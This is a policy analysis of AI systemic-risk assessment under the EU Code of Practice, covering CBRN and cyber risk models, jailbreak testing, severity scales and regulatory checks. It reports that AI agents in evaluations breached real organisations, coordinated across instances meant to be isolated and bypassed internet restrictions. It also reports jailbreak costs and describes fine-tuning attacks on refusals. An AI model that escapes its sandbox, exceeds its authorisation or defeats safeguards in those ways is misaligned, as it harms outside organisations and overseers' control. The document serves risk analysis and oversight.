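- **Competency:** whether the model causes harm by succeeding at a task or by failing.
- **Entity:** whether humans or AI systems act.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is responsible or several interact.
- **Linearity:** whether the steps follow one another directly or involve feedback.
- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads to outsiders.
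- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Under this scheme, CBRN risk is intentional, relies on a competent model and follows a fairly direct path. Cyber offence is similar, except that an AI could carry out the whole attack. Gradual loss of control is unintentional and arises from many interacting systems. This makes its risk harder to calculate, because multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps is much easier than doing so through many feedback loops. Some of the labels are doubtful. For example, Chin classes the reach of CBRN as internal, meaning the harm stays mostly with those directly involved, which can't be right for a contagious pathogen.

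To turn pathways into an estimate, a provider multiplies the probability of each scenario by its severity and adds up the results:

expected harm = (probability₁ × severity₁) + (probability₂ × severity₂) + …

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits the risk from attacks into the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attack has three stages and each has a 50% chance, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time. But attackers often have more than one way to complete a stage. If one stage has two independent routes, each with a 50% chance, the chance of completing that stage rises to 75% and the chance of the whole attack succeeding rises to about 19%. A provider that models only one route will underestimate the risk.

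Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does the full calculation for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. He starts with the number of people who have the relevant resources, then estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many could overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

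He compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI helps with both laboratory work and planning. By his definition, AI reaches the laboratory threshold when it enables an additional 10% of science and technology graduates to make an influenza virus in a controlled trial. The figures assume no new safeguards.

| | Baseline | With AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to make a virus and overcome practical obstacles | 89,000 | 981,000 |
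| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Deaths if an epidemic starts | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% interval for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths rather than 2,000. The figures probably differ because Righetti's simulation draws each input from a wide range, so multiplying the central figures doesn't reproduce its result exactly.

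In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are graduates without laboratory training, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. A provider that looked only at uplift would miss this difference. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, his estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

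Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own median estimates of 2,000 deaths at baseline and 8,000 with AI help. Their agreement with Righetti on the baseline is encouraging, but their intervals were also very wide, ranging from 550 to 250,000 deaths in the scenario with AI help. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, which is less than half the figure that the US state thresholds imply.

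*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the severity of AI misuse in cyber offence. The researchers modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and estimated the yearly financial loss from each. In seven of the nine, expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Losses rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. That assumption is probably a better guide to the strongest models of 2026.

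Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the others, the team relied on a language model playing five different experts. Where the team could compare the two, the humans predicted far larger increases in total risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success, so severity was among the least certain parts of the calculation, even for a type of crime with many past cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

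For CBRN, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers rely so much on uplift studies because reliable risk estimates are lacking. A provider that distrusts numbers can still grade each factor separately in words. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does this for the ways conflicts could worsen catastrophic terrorism. For one pathway, the transfer of capabilities, it rates an effect on the number of attempts as unlikely, on their success as highly likely, and on severity as a realistic possibility. A provider can't combine such grades into a total, but they show which factor the result depends on.

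### Equal expected harm, different risks

Even when probabilities and death tolls are known exactly, expected harm doesn't show how widely the outcomes could vary. Suppose one AI model creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Another has a fault that is certain to kill 100 people a year in separate accidents. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year (1% × 10,000 and 100% × 100). Over ten years, the fault kills 1,000 people, while there is about a 90% chance that the disaster doesn't happen at all.

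A regulator might still rank the disaster higher, partly because the estimates for it are likely to be too low. Ten thousand casualties at once can overwhelm hospitals, so some people die who would have survived an ordinary accident. The 1% is also much less certain than the 100 deaths. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the middle estimate is still 1%, but the average is 3.7% and the expected toll is 370 deaths. Righetti's interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help is skewed in the same way, from 0.15% to 13% with a central estimate of 1%.

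The other reason is that people can learn from repeated accidents. After the first few deaths, investigators can find the fault and the provider can fix it, so the toll may not stay at 100 a year for long. A disaster gives them no such chance beforehand unless smaller incidents provide a warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether there would be such warnings with AI, and some members expected them to prompt protective rules before a global catastrophe.

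Once a regulator has corrected the numbers, any further preference for preventing the disaster is a value judgement. Many people would share it, because a society can absorb 100 deaths a year more easily than the sudden loss of a town. The US state laws build in a similar preference by counting only harm from a single incident. But money spent preventing the disaster can't also be spent fixing the fault, and each death from the fault is as great a loss as a death in the disaster. It seems best to include the follow-on deaths and the uncertainty in the estimate itself, and to state any additional weight openly. A probability distribution, which Measure 3.4 allows, would let the AI Office see both.

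### What the 2026 incidents establish

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a cyber evaluation, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

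On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

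For cyber offence, these cases show that current models can break into real organisations as well as practice networks, which removes much of the doubt about whether the test results carry over to real targets.

They support a narrower conclusion about loss of control. The agents acted without their developers' authorisation and coordinated in large numbers, all before OpenAI knew. That fits the part of the Code's definition about failing to direct a model reliably. It doesn't show that OpenAI could not shut the agents down, and it falls far short of the takeover scenario in Chin's pathway, which begins with a superintelligent AI and ends in human extinction.

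We can learn little about severity from the incidents. Figures such as 700 agents and three organisations measure the extent of the activity, not the harm to anyone. The breaches happened during evaluations, so they don't show how often ordinary users' agents would behave like this. The public count is also incomplete, since a company can only disclose a breach that someone has noticed.

The incidents expose a gap in the risk models. Every scenario in the work of Murray and colleagues starts with a malicious human attacker, but the Hugging Face incident had none. Summing risk over scenarios counts any omitted scenario as zero risk, so a provider should add one that involves no malicious human attacker.

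No comparable CBRN event involving AI is publicly known, but this is very weak evidence that the risk is exaggerated. Suppose the true risk of a large human-caused epidemic is either 0.3% or 1.5% a year, the two figures from the specialists' forecast. Three years without such an epidemic would be 99% likely at the lower risk and 96% likely at the higher one, so they barely help to tell the two apart. It would take almost 60 years without one to double the odds in favour of the lower figure.

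The absence of an attack is equally weak evidence of danger. A rare event doesn't become more likely because it hasn't happened yet, and high scores on biology tests don't mean that an attack is coming. There may have been no attack because few people want to carry one out, because safeguards stopped those who wanted to, or because the work is still too hard. Each explanation has different implications for a new model, and the absence of an attack is consistent with all three explanations.

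Even an actual attack might not show how severe the risk is. Chin recounts that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others, and that the attacker had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. A similarly small attack carried out with AI assistance would show that models can contribute to biological weapons, but it would provide little evidence about how likely a pandemic is.

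### Agreement, conflict and missing data

The sources agree most about cyber offence. Experts expect serious harm from it, AI increases losses in most of the modelled scenarios, and models have broken into real organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Its median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Because loss figures are released regularly, a provider can check forecasts like these every year and correct its estimate.

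Righetti's baseline for biology, 0.15% a year, is close to the specialists' 0.3%, allowing for his narrower scenario. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because a risk model of this kind mainly organises expert opinion, and he used a survey from the specialists' forecasting study to help estimate laboratory success. The laboratory trial was a more independent check, and it lowered the forecasts.

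The sharpest conflict is over which risk to rank first. CBRN has a larger worst case than cyber offence, which is more frequent and better evidenced. A provider that ranks by likelihood would therefore put cyber offence first, while one that ranks by the worst plausible outcome would choose CBRN or loss of control. Expected harm could in principle settle the order, but the estimated range for a single biological scenario spans a factor of more than 200, which is wide enough to support almost any ranking.

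Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm.

Under the Code's precautionary recital, providers extrapolate from current trends where the science is incomplete, which favours acting early. A provider therefore can't leave a risk off its list just because nobody has measured it. But the recital is about identifying risks, and it doesn't give a probability or a death toll, or specify how far into the future to extend a trend.

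A provider's estimate can depend on which trend it uses. For a 2026 model, it could extrapolate from biology test scores, which have risen quickly, and use something like Righetti's 1% a year. Or it could start from the 2025 laboratory trial, as the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues did. They predicted that only 7% of beginners with language models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That forecast is far from Righetti's scenario, which assumes that an additional 10% of graduates could make influenza, and would suggest a figure closer to his baseline.

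A precautionary approach would use the higher figure until someone repeats the trial with current models. This seems right for deciding on safeguards, because underestimating the risk could do far more harm than overestimating it. When comparing CBRN with other risks, though, a provider should report both figures. If it used a cautious estimate for CBRN and a central one for cyber offence, part of the difference between them would come from the choice of method.

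## How jailbreak and red-teaming results enter the assessment

Red-teaming can show what a model can do and whether safeguards stop people from using those capabilities. The Code uses these findings at different points. A provider determines a model's capability tier by fully eliciting its capabilities, so a jailbreak doesn't raise the tier. But the provider's judgement that the residual risk is acceptable depends on the safeguards, so a jailbreak can overturn it.

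Suppose the company in the earlier example releases its Tier 2 model, which scored 72 on tasks related to biological weapons, with filters and identity checks. Someone then finds a jailbreak that defeats the filters. The model is no more capable than before, so its score and tier stay the same. But many more people can now use that capability, and the company's reason for considering the release safe no longer holds. The company has to repair the filters, restrict access or withdraw the model.

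In some cases, a jailbreak can change a model's tier. If the testers worked with a version that refused many of their questions, a jailbreak may reveal capabilities they missed, and the company should then correct the tier. A company may also define its tiers partly by estimated risk, in which case weaker safeguards could move the model to a higher tier.

### Where the Code deals with jailbreaks

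Appendix 1.3.3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. A fine-tuning attack trains the model further to remove its refusals. How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the provider releases the model. The Code sets no maximum for the share of attacks that may succeed.

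Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's acceptance decision depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the provider must test it. A light test of a filter may be enough if the risk would be acceptable without it, but the provider must attack the filter with state-of-the-art techniques if the whole case for release depends on it. The provider must also consider whether anyone has already got around the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective. The appendix includes safeguards that are "subverted", which matters most for loss of control, where the model itself may be the adversary.

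Developers have already relied on safeguards for much of their case for releasing some models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. For such models, testing the safeguards is as important as testing the models' biological capabilities.

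The safety margin must also allow for people getting around safeguards. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. The difference may be the most useful number in the report for judging jailbreaks, because it is roughly the risk that would return if the safeguards failed completely.

After release, a provider must update its Model Report within a "reasonable amount of time" if a new jailbreak materially undermines the report's justification. The fixed deadlines of two to 15 days apply only to serious incidents, so they don't cover a published jailbreak that has not yet led to harm. This seems too loose for a universal jailbreak, which anyone can copy as soon as it is public.

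### How safeguards change expected harm

An invented example shows how much can depend on safeguards. The harm that a model adds is:

added harm = attempts × baseline success × (uplift − 1) × share of attackers who get past safeguards × harm per success

Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack. Without the model, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, so the expected toll is 20 deaths a year. The model triples each group's chance of success, so uplift is 3. The formula subtracts 1 from the uplift to exclude the 20 deaths expected without the model.

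If every group gets past the safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.001 × 2 × 1 × 1,000 = 40 expected deaths a year. If only a tenth of them do, it adds 4. Under Measure 7.3, a provider compares these two figures. The model's capability and tier are the same in both cases.

A provider might reasonably accept 4 deaths but not 40, or accept neither. If it would accept 4, its decision depends entirely on the estimate that a tenth of attackers get through, and that estimate has to come from red-teaming.

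That estimate may be too low if the attackers who get through are also the most dangerous. Suppose two of the 20 groups are skilled, with a 0.55% chance of success each, and the other 18 have a 0.05% chance. The average is still 0.1%. But if the two skilled groups are the ones that beat the safeguards, the model adds 2 × 0.0055 × 2 × 1,000 = 22 expected deaths rather than 4. This example may exaggerate the problem, since people skilled in biology aren't necessarily skilled at jailbreaking, and experts may get less uplift than novices. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that the people its filters stop are a random sample of attackers.

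### When attackers share a jailbreak

The calculation is easiest to defend if attackers succeed or fail independently. If each of the 20 groups had a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, about two would succeed in a typical year, and the chance of all 20 succeeding would be negligible.

A published universal jailbreak invalidates this assumption. One person does the difficult work and everyone else copies it, so the share of attackers who get through rises from a tenth to nearly all of them. While the jailbreak works, the model adds deaths at a rate of 40 a year. If the provider takes about five weeks, or a tenth of the year, to block it, the average share for the year is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%, and the model adds 7.6 expected deaths. This estimate may be too low, because attackers keep the answers they obtained before the jailbreak was blocked.

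An average can also hide the risk from a jailbreak that many attackers share. If nobody gets past the safeguards in nine years out of ten and everyone does in the tenth, the model adds an average of 4 deaths a year, the same as if each attacker had an independent 10% chance of success every year. A red-team report that gives only a 10% success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. It should also state whether the successes came from one reusable technique or from many unrelated attempts.

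### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But the effort varied by category. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) reports that defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

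Safeguards have also improved quickly. Davies describes models' resistance rising from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a rise from minutes to several hours between model generations. These figures all come from the same institute, so they don't independently confirm one another.

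The institute attributes most of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks to how much effort companies put into their defences. Davies adds that capability benchmark scores explain only about 10% of it (R² = 0.097). A regulator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

The gap between five hours and ten minutes also affects any ranking by residual risk. Developers seem to guard against biological misuse much better than other kinds of misuse, so a less severe harm could rank above biological weapons because a company has done less to prevent it.

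The best public comparison of named models in 2026 is a leaderboard from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, presented in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find one.

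| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains tested; $24 for cyber alone |

These results look better for the two strongest models than the UK institute's earlier finding that every system was vulnerable. Their safeguards may be stronger, but the methods also differ. Human experts can adapt, while the toolkit uses a fixed set of techniques. FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and that it withheld some attacks. It describes its results as a lower bound on vulnerability and does not certify any model as secure.

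The cost estimates cover only finding a jailbreak, which one person has to do once. Everyone who copies it afterwards pays nothing. A cost of $14,000 might deter a lone novice, but it would hardly deter the well-resourced teams in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

FAR.AI points out that a determined attacker can also switch models, for example by trying Grok 4.5 if Fable 5 refuses. Anthropic would be right to count that attacker as stopped by its safeguards, but the attack may still go ahead. If the AI Office reads each company's Model Report separately, it could find every estimate of residual risk accurate and still miss how much the total risk depends on the weakest safeguards among capable models.

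### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a jailbreak report played a part in the US government's decision to impose export controls on two of the company's models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, the government imposed the controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

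The Amazon researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

In the formula's terms, Anthropic argues that uplift was 1. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, the added harm is zero even when all of them get past the safeguards. This is a good argument about the outputs in the report, but weaker evidence about what else other people might have produced with the technique. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the answer.

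The government's reasons are less clear. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* attributes the suspension to the model's reported cyber capabilities. The two explanations are compatible, because even a narrow jailbreak is more worrying when the model is very capable.

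Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the jailbreak that prompted the suspension changed the residual risk very little, but nobody had an agreed way to establish that on 12 June.

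### Scales for grading a jailbreak

Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests that the classifiers stop only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

After the suspension, the company published a more detailed draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score comes from four criteria:

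| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches or greatly accelerates experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

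Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy and widespread it is.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability, to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity depends on the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

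This is the right way to measure the harm that one jailbreak adds, but when the comparison includes other AI models, companies whose models have equally weak safeguards can each say that a jailbreak of their own model gives attackers nothing new. The American state laws avoid this problem because they do not exempt information that is available only from another foundation model. A regulator could ask for two scores, one measured against all existing tools and one against tools other than AI models.

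Adding up the criteria is also questionable, because expected harm is the product of its factors. A jailbreak that almost nobody can obtain should pose little immediate risk, even if it scores highly on everything else. But addition may be a reasonable compromise, because a confidential jailbreak can leak, and scoring it at zero would give the developer no reason to fix it quickly.

The scale covers only cyber offence. Capability gain and breadth would carry over to biological weapons fairly easily, but ease of weaponisation would be harder to carry over. It measures the effort needed to turn a jailbreak into a working attack, and in biology most of that effort would happen in a laboratory.

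0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, has a broader scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* page describes a score from 0 to 10 for ranking techniques, and its *Quantifying the Unruly* lists the criteria as severity, flexibility and real-world impact. One of its tests, on anthrax, checks a model's answer for expected kinds of content, and 0DIN accepts a jailbreak for a bounty if the answer scores at least 70%. Grading this way is fast and consistent, but an answer can cover the expected topics and still be wrong, as the models' advice in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial often was.

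The Code doesn't use a severity scale for jailbreaks, though a provider could easily add one. The Model Report must already state the conditions under which its justification would fail. "A confirmed jailbreak at CJS-3 or above" would be a much clearer condition than "a material weakening of safeguards".

A scale is only useful for jailbreaks that someone reports. The Code suggests bug bounties and reporting channels as ways to monitor a model after release. Anthropic opened a reporting channel for Fable 5, and AI Frontiers praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings and inform other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay researchers and accepts only cyber jailbreaks. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

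### Average or worst case?

A provider also has to decide how to summarise thousands of test results, and the Systemic Risk Index shows how much this choice matters. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced the index in September. The index sorts 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four specified risks and scores 18 models on how safely they respond, with higher scores meaning safer responses.

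The researchers didn't count the original versions of the questions, because models may have seen them in training. They changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed each request in a realistic working scenario, with background documents and some pressure to complete the task. The average score counts all these versions. The worst-case score is the average of the model's least safe response to each item.

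| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 73.22 | 16.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.70 | 65.35 | 18.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.25 | 30.79 | 29.46 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 | 28.59 |

Scores fell by 14 to 37 points across all 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average safety score, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 14 points lower. A regulator who saw only the averages would think the two models were equally well protected.

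For CBRN and cyber offence, the worst-case result is a better guide than the average, because an attacker can rephrase a request until something works and needs only one good answer. The average is more relevant for harm that comes from ordinary use. If a chatbot occasionally manipulates people without anyone trying to make it do so, the total harm depends on how often this happens.

A worst-case score depends on the number of attempts. A model that responds safely 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would respond safely on all of five attempts 59% of the time, but on all of 20 attempts only 12% of the time. A company could improve its score by making fewer attempts, so a regulator would have to set the number.

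Because the worst-case score takes the minimum, it may also record a failure that never happened if a rewrite makes a harmful request harmless or the grader makes a mistake. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten requests still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% did for manipulation. This is another reason to prefer the average for manipulation.

Neither score shows how well a model would resist a serious attack, because the index uses rewording and realistic scenarios rather than jailbreaks refined against a particular model. A low worst-case score is good evidence of weak safeguards, since the model failed under little pressure, but a high score is only a reason to proceed to proper red-teaming.

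MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, measures a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's ordinary safety results and its results under well-known jailbreaks. The gap is useful for finding models whose good behaviour is fragile, but a model that was never safe can have a small gap, so a regulator also needs the score under attack. On the Systemic Risk Index, for example, Mistral Small 4 falls by less than Llama 3.1 8B, but its worst-case score is less than half of Llama's.

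The index can also combine safety with capability, using a slider that sets the weight of each. At the halfway setting, the combined score is √(safety × (100 − capability)). A capable model with a safety score of 73 and a capability score of 56 then gets about 57, as does a weak model with scores of 36 and 10. Yet jailbreaking the capable model could do great harm, while jailbreaking the weak one might do very little. Emmerson and colleagues offer the slider so that users can explore such assumptions, but a decision under the Code should keep the safety and capability scores separate.

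### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b scores almost the same on the index as the company's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, with a worst case of 65.94 against 65.35. But misuse is harder to prevent with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing. The developer can't see this happening or suspend the user's account.

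Close to 100% of attackers with the skill and equipment to retrain an open-weight model can get past its safeguards. In the invented example, the residual risk would be close to 40 expected deaths, whatever the developer's refusal tests showed. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and the UK institute reports more limited progress in defending them.

Measure 5.1 names fine-tuning attacks and makes the required robustness depend on the release strategy. A provider that wants to publish a model's weights therefore has to show that the risk is acceptable with the refusals removed, and the model's capability tier effectively determines whether it is. The safeguard most likely to survive such attacks is one that lowers the capability, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, which is among the Code's examples. If it worked, it would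 also lower the model's tier, which a filter would not do.

Mistakes are hard to correct once a model's weights are public. If someone jailbreaks a closed model, the provider can update its filters or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Measure 4.2 also mentions recalling a model, but a provider can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually, which gives red-teamers time to find problems while the provider can still act on them. A provider can't recall stolen weights either, so a closed model's residual risk depends on the provider's security as well as its filters.

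An open release also changes the assessment of later models. Suppose an open-weight model gives attackers an uplift of 3, raising expected deaths from 20 to 60 a year. A closed model of the same ability, released a year later, adds nothing to what attackers already have, so its provider could report an added risk of zero even though expected deaths remain at 60 a year. Under Measure 7.5, providers must tell the AI Office if their models materially change the wider risk landscape. An open-weight release near a dangerous tier is a clear case for such a report, because it raises the baseline against which every later provider will measure uplift.

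## Who checks a developer's risk classification

The AI Office checks a provider's decision after the provider has placed its model in a tier and judged the risks acceptable. The provider must explain that decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. A provider that delivers an interim version on time can send the full report up to 15 business days later.

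The first check on a developer's risk classification should be internal. Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Assurance is the closest to an audit, because its purpose is to establish whether the company's risk management works. But the people responsible for it may be the company's own employees.

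### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify going ahead, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail. The provider must also describe how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to explain how it identified and analysed the risks, how uncertain it is, and what it assumed about the model's use. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must give the results and describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples may reveal an obvious problem, such as a model that failed because its tools were broken, but they are too few to check the grading. If graders had marked a fifth of the answers wrongly, five random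 samples would include none of those answers about a third of the time.

Under Measure 7.4, the provider must attach any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, why the Code allowed this.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The cause could be a serious incident, a new way of using the model or a gain in capability from extra tools. If the provider causes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the changed model. The company in the earlier example allowed a three-point margin for tools it planned to add. If a new tool raised the model's score by six points, the company would have to redo its assessment before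 offering that tool to users.

Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model and its surroundings have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models applies to every identified risk.

### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires providers to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A provider can go without outside evaluators only if the shortcut applies to that risk, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

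A search for qualified evaluators could quite plausibly fail. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool as thin. Under the Code, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field, experience of testing models and good information security, and few organisations have all three.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were positive overall but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria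 for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response in October and said its views may change as the field develops.

Independence will probably be the harder criterion to apply. The provider chooses its evaluators and may pay them, and an organisation that specialises in frontier models has only a few possible clients. If the AI Office sets the standard too high, more providers could truthfully say they found nobody qualified, and their models would go without outside testing. A score seems better than a pass or fail, because it would let the AI Office give less weight to a report from a less independent evaluator without discarding it.

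Evaluators also need enough access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for deeper access, and Future of Life Institute (2026) told the Commission that access affects both the rigour of an evaluation and how much others can trust it. For risk tiers, the main danger of limited access is poor elicitation. An evaluator who can't retrain the model or turn off its refusals may report much weaker capabilities than a skilled attacker could elicit.

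Embedded evaluation would give outsiders the most access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines it as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. The AI Office will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027. It has asked experts whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models the provider uses only internally. It has also asked what evaluators may publish and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their findings.

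An embedded evaluator could notice things a Model Report might leave out, such as a worrying test the company ran. But people who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. The AI Office has therefore also raised the possibility of cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office doesn't have to accept what a provider or its evaluators report. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the following powers, mostly through the AI Office:

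1. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its obligations. It can also require measures to reduce the risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.
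4. Under the same article, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
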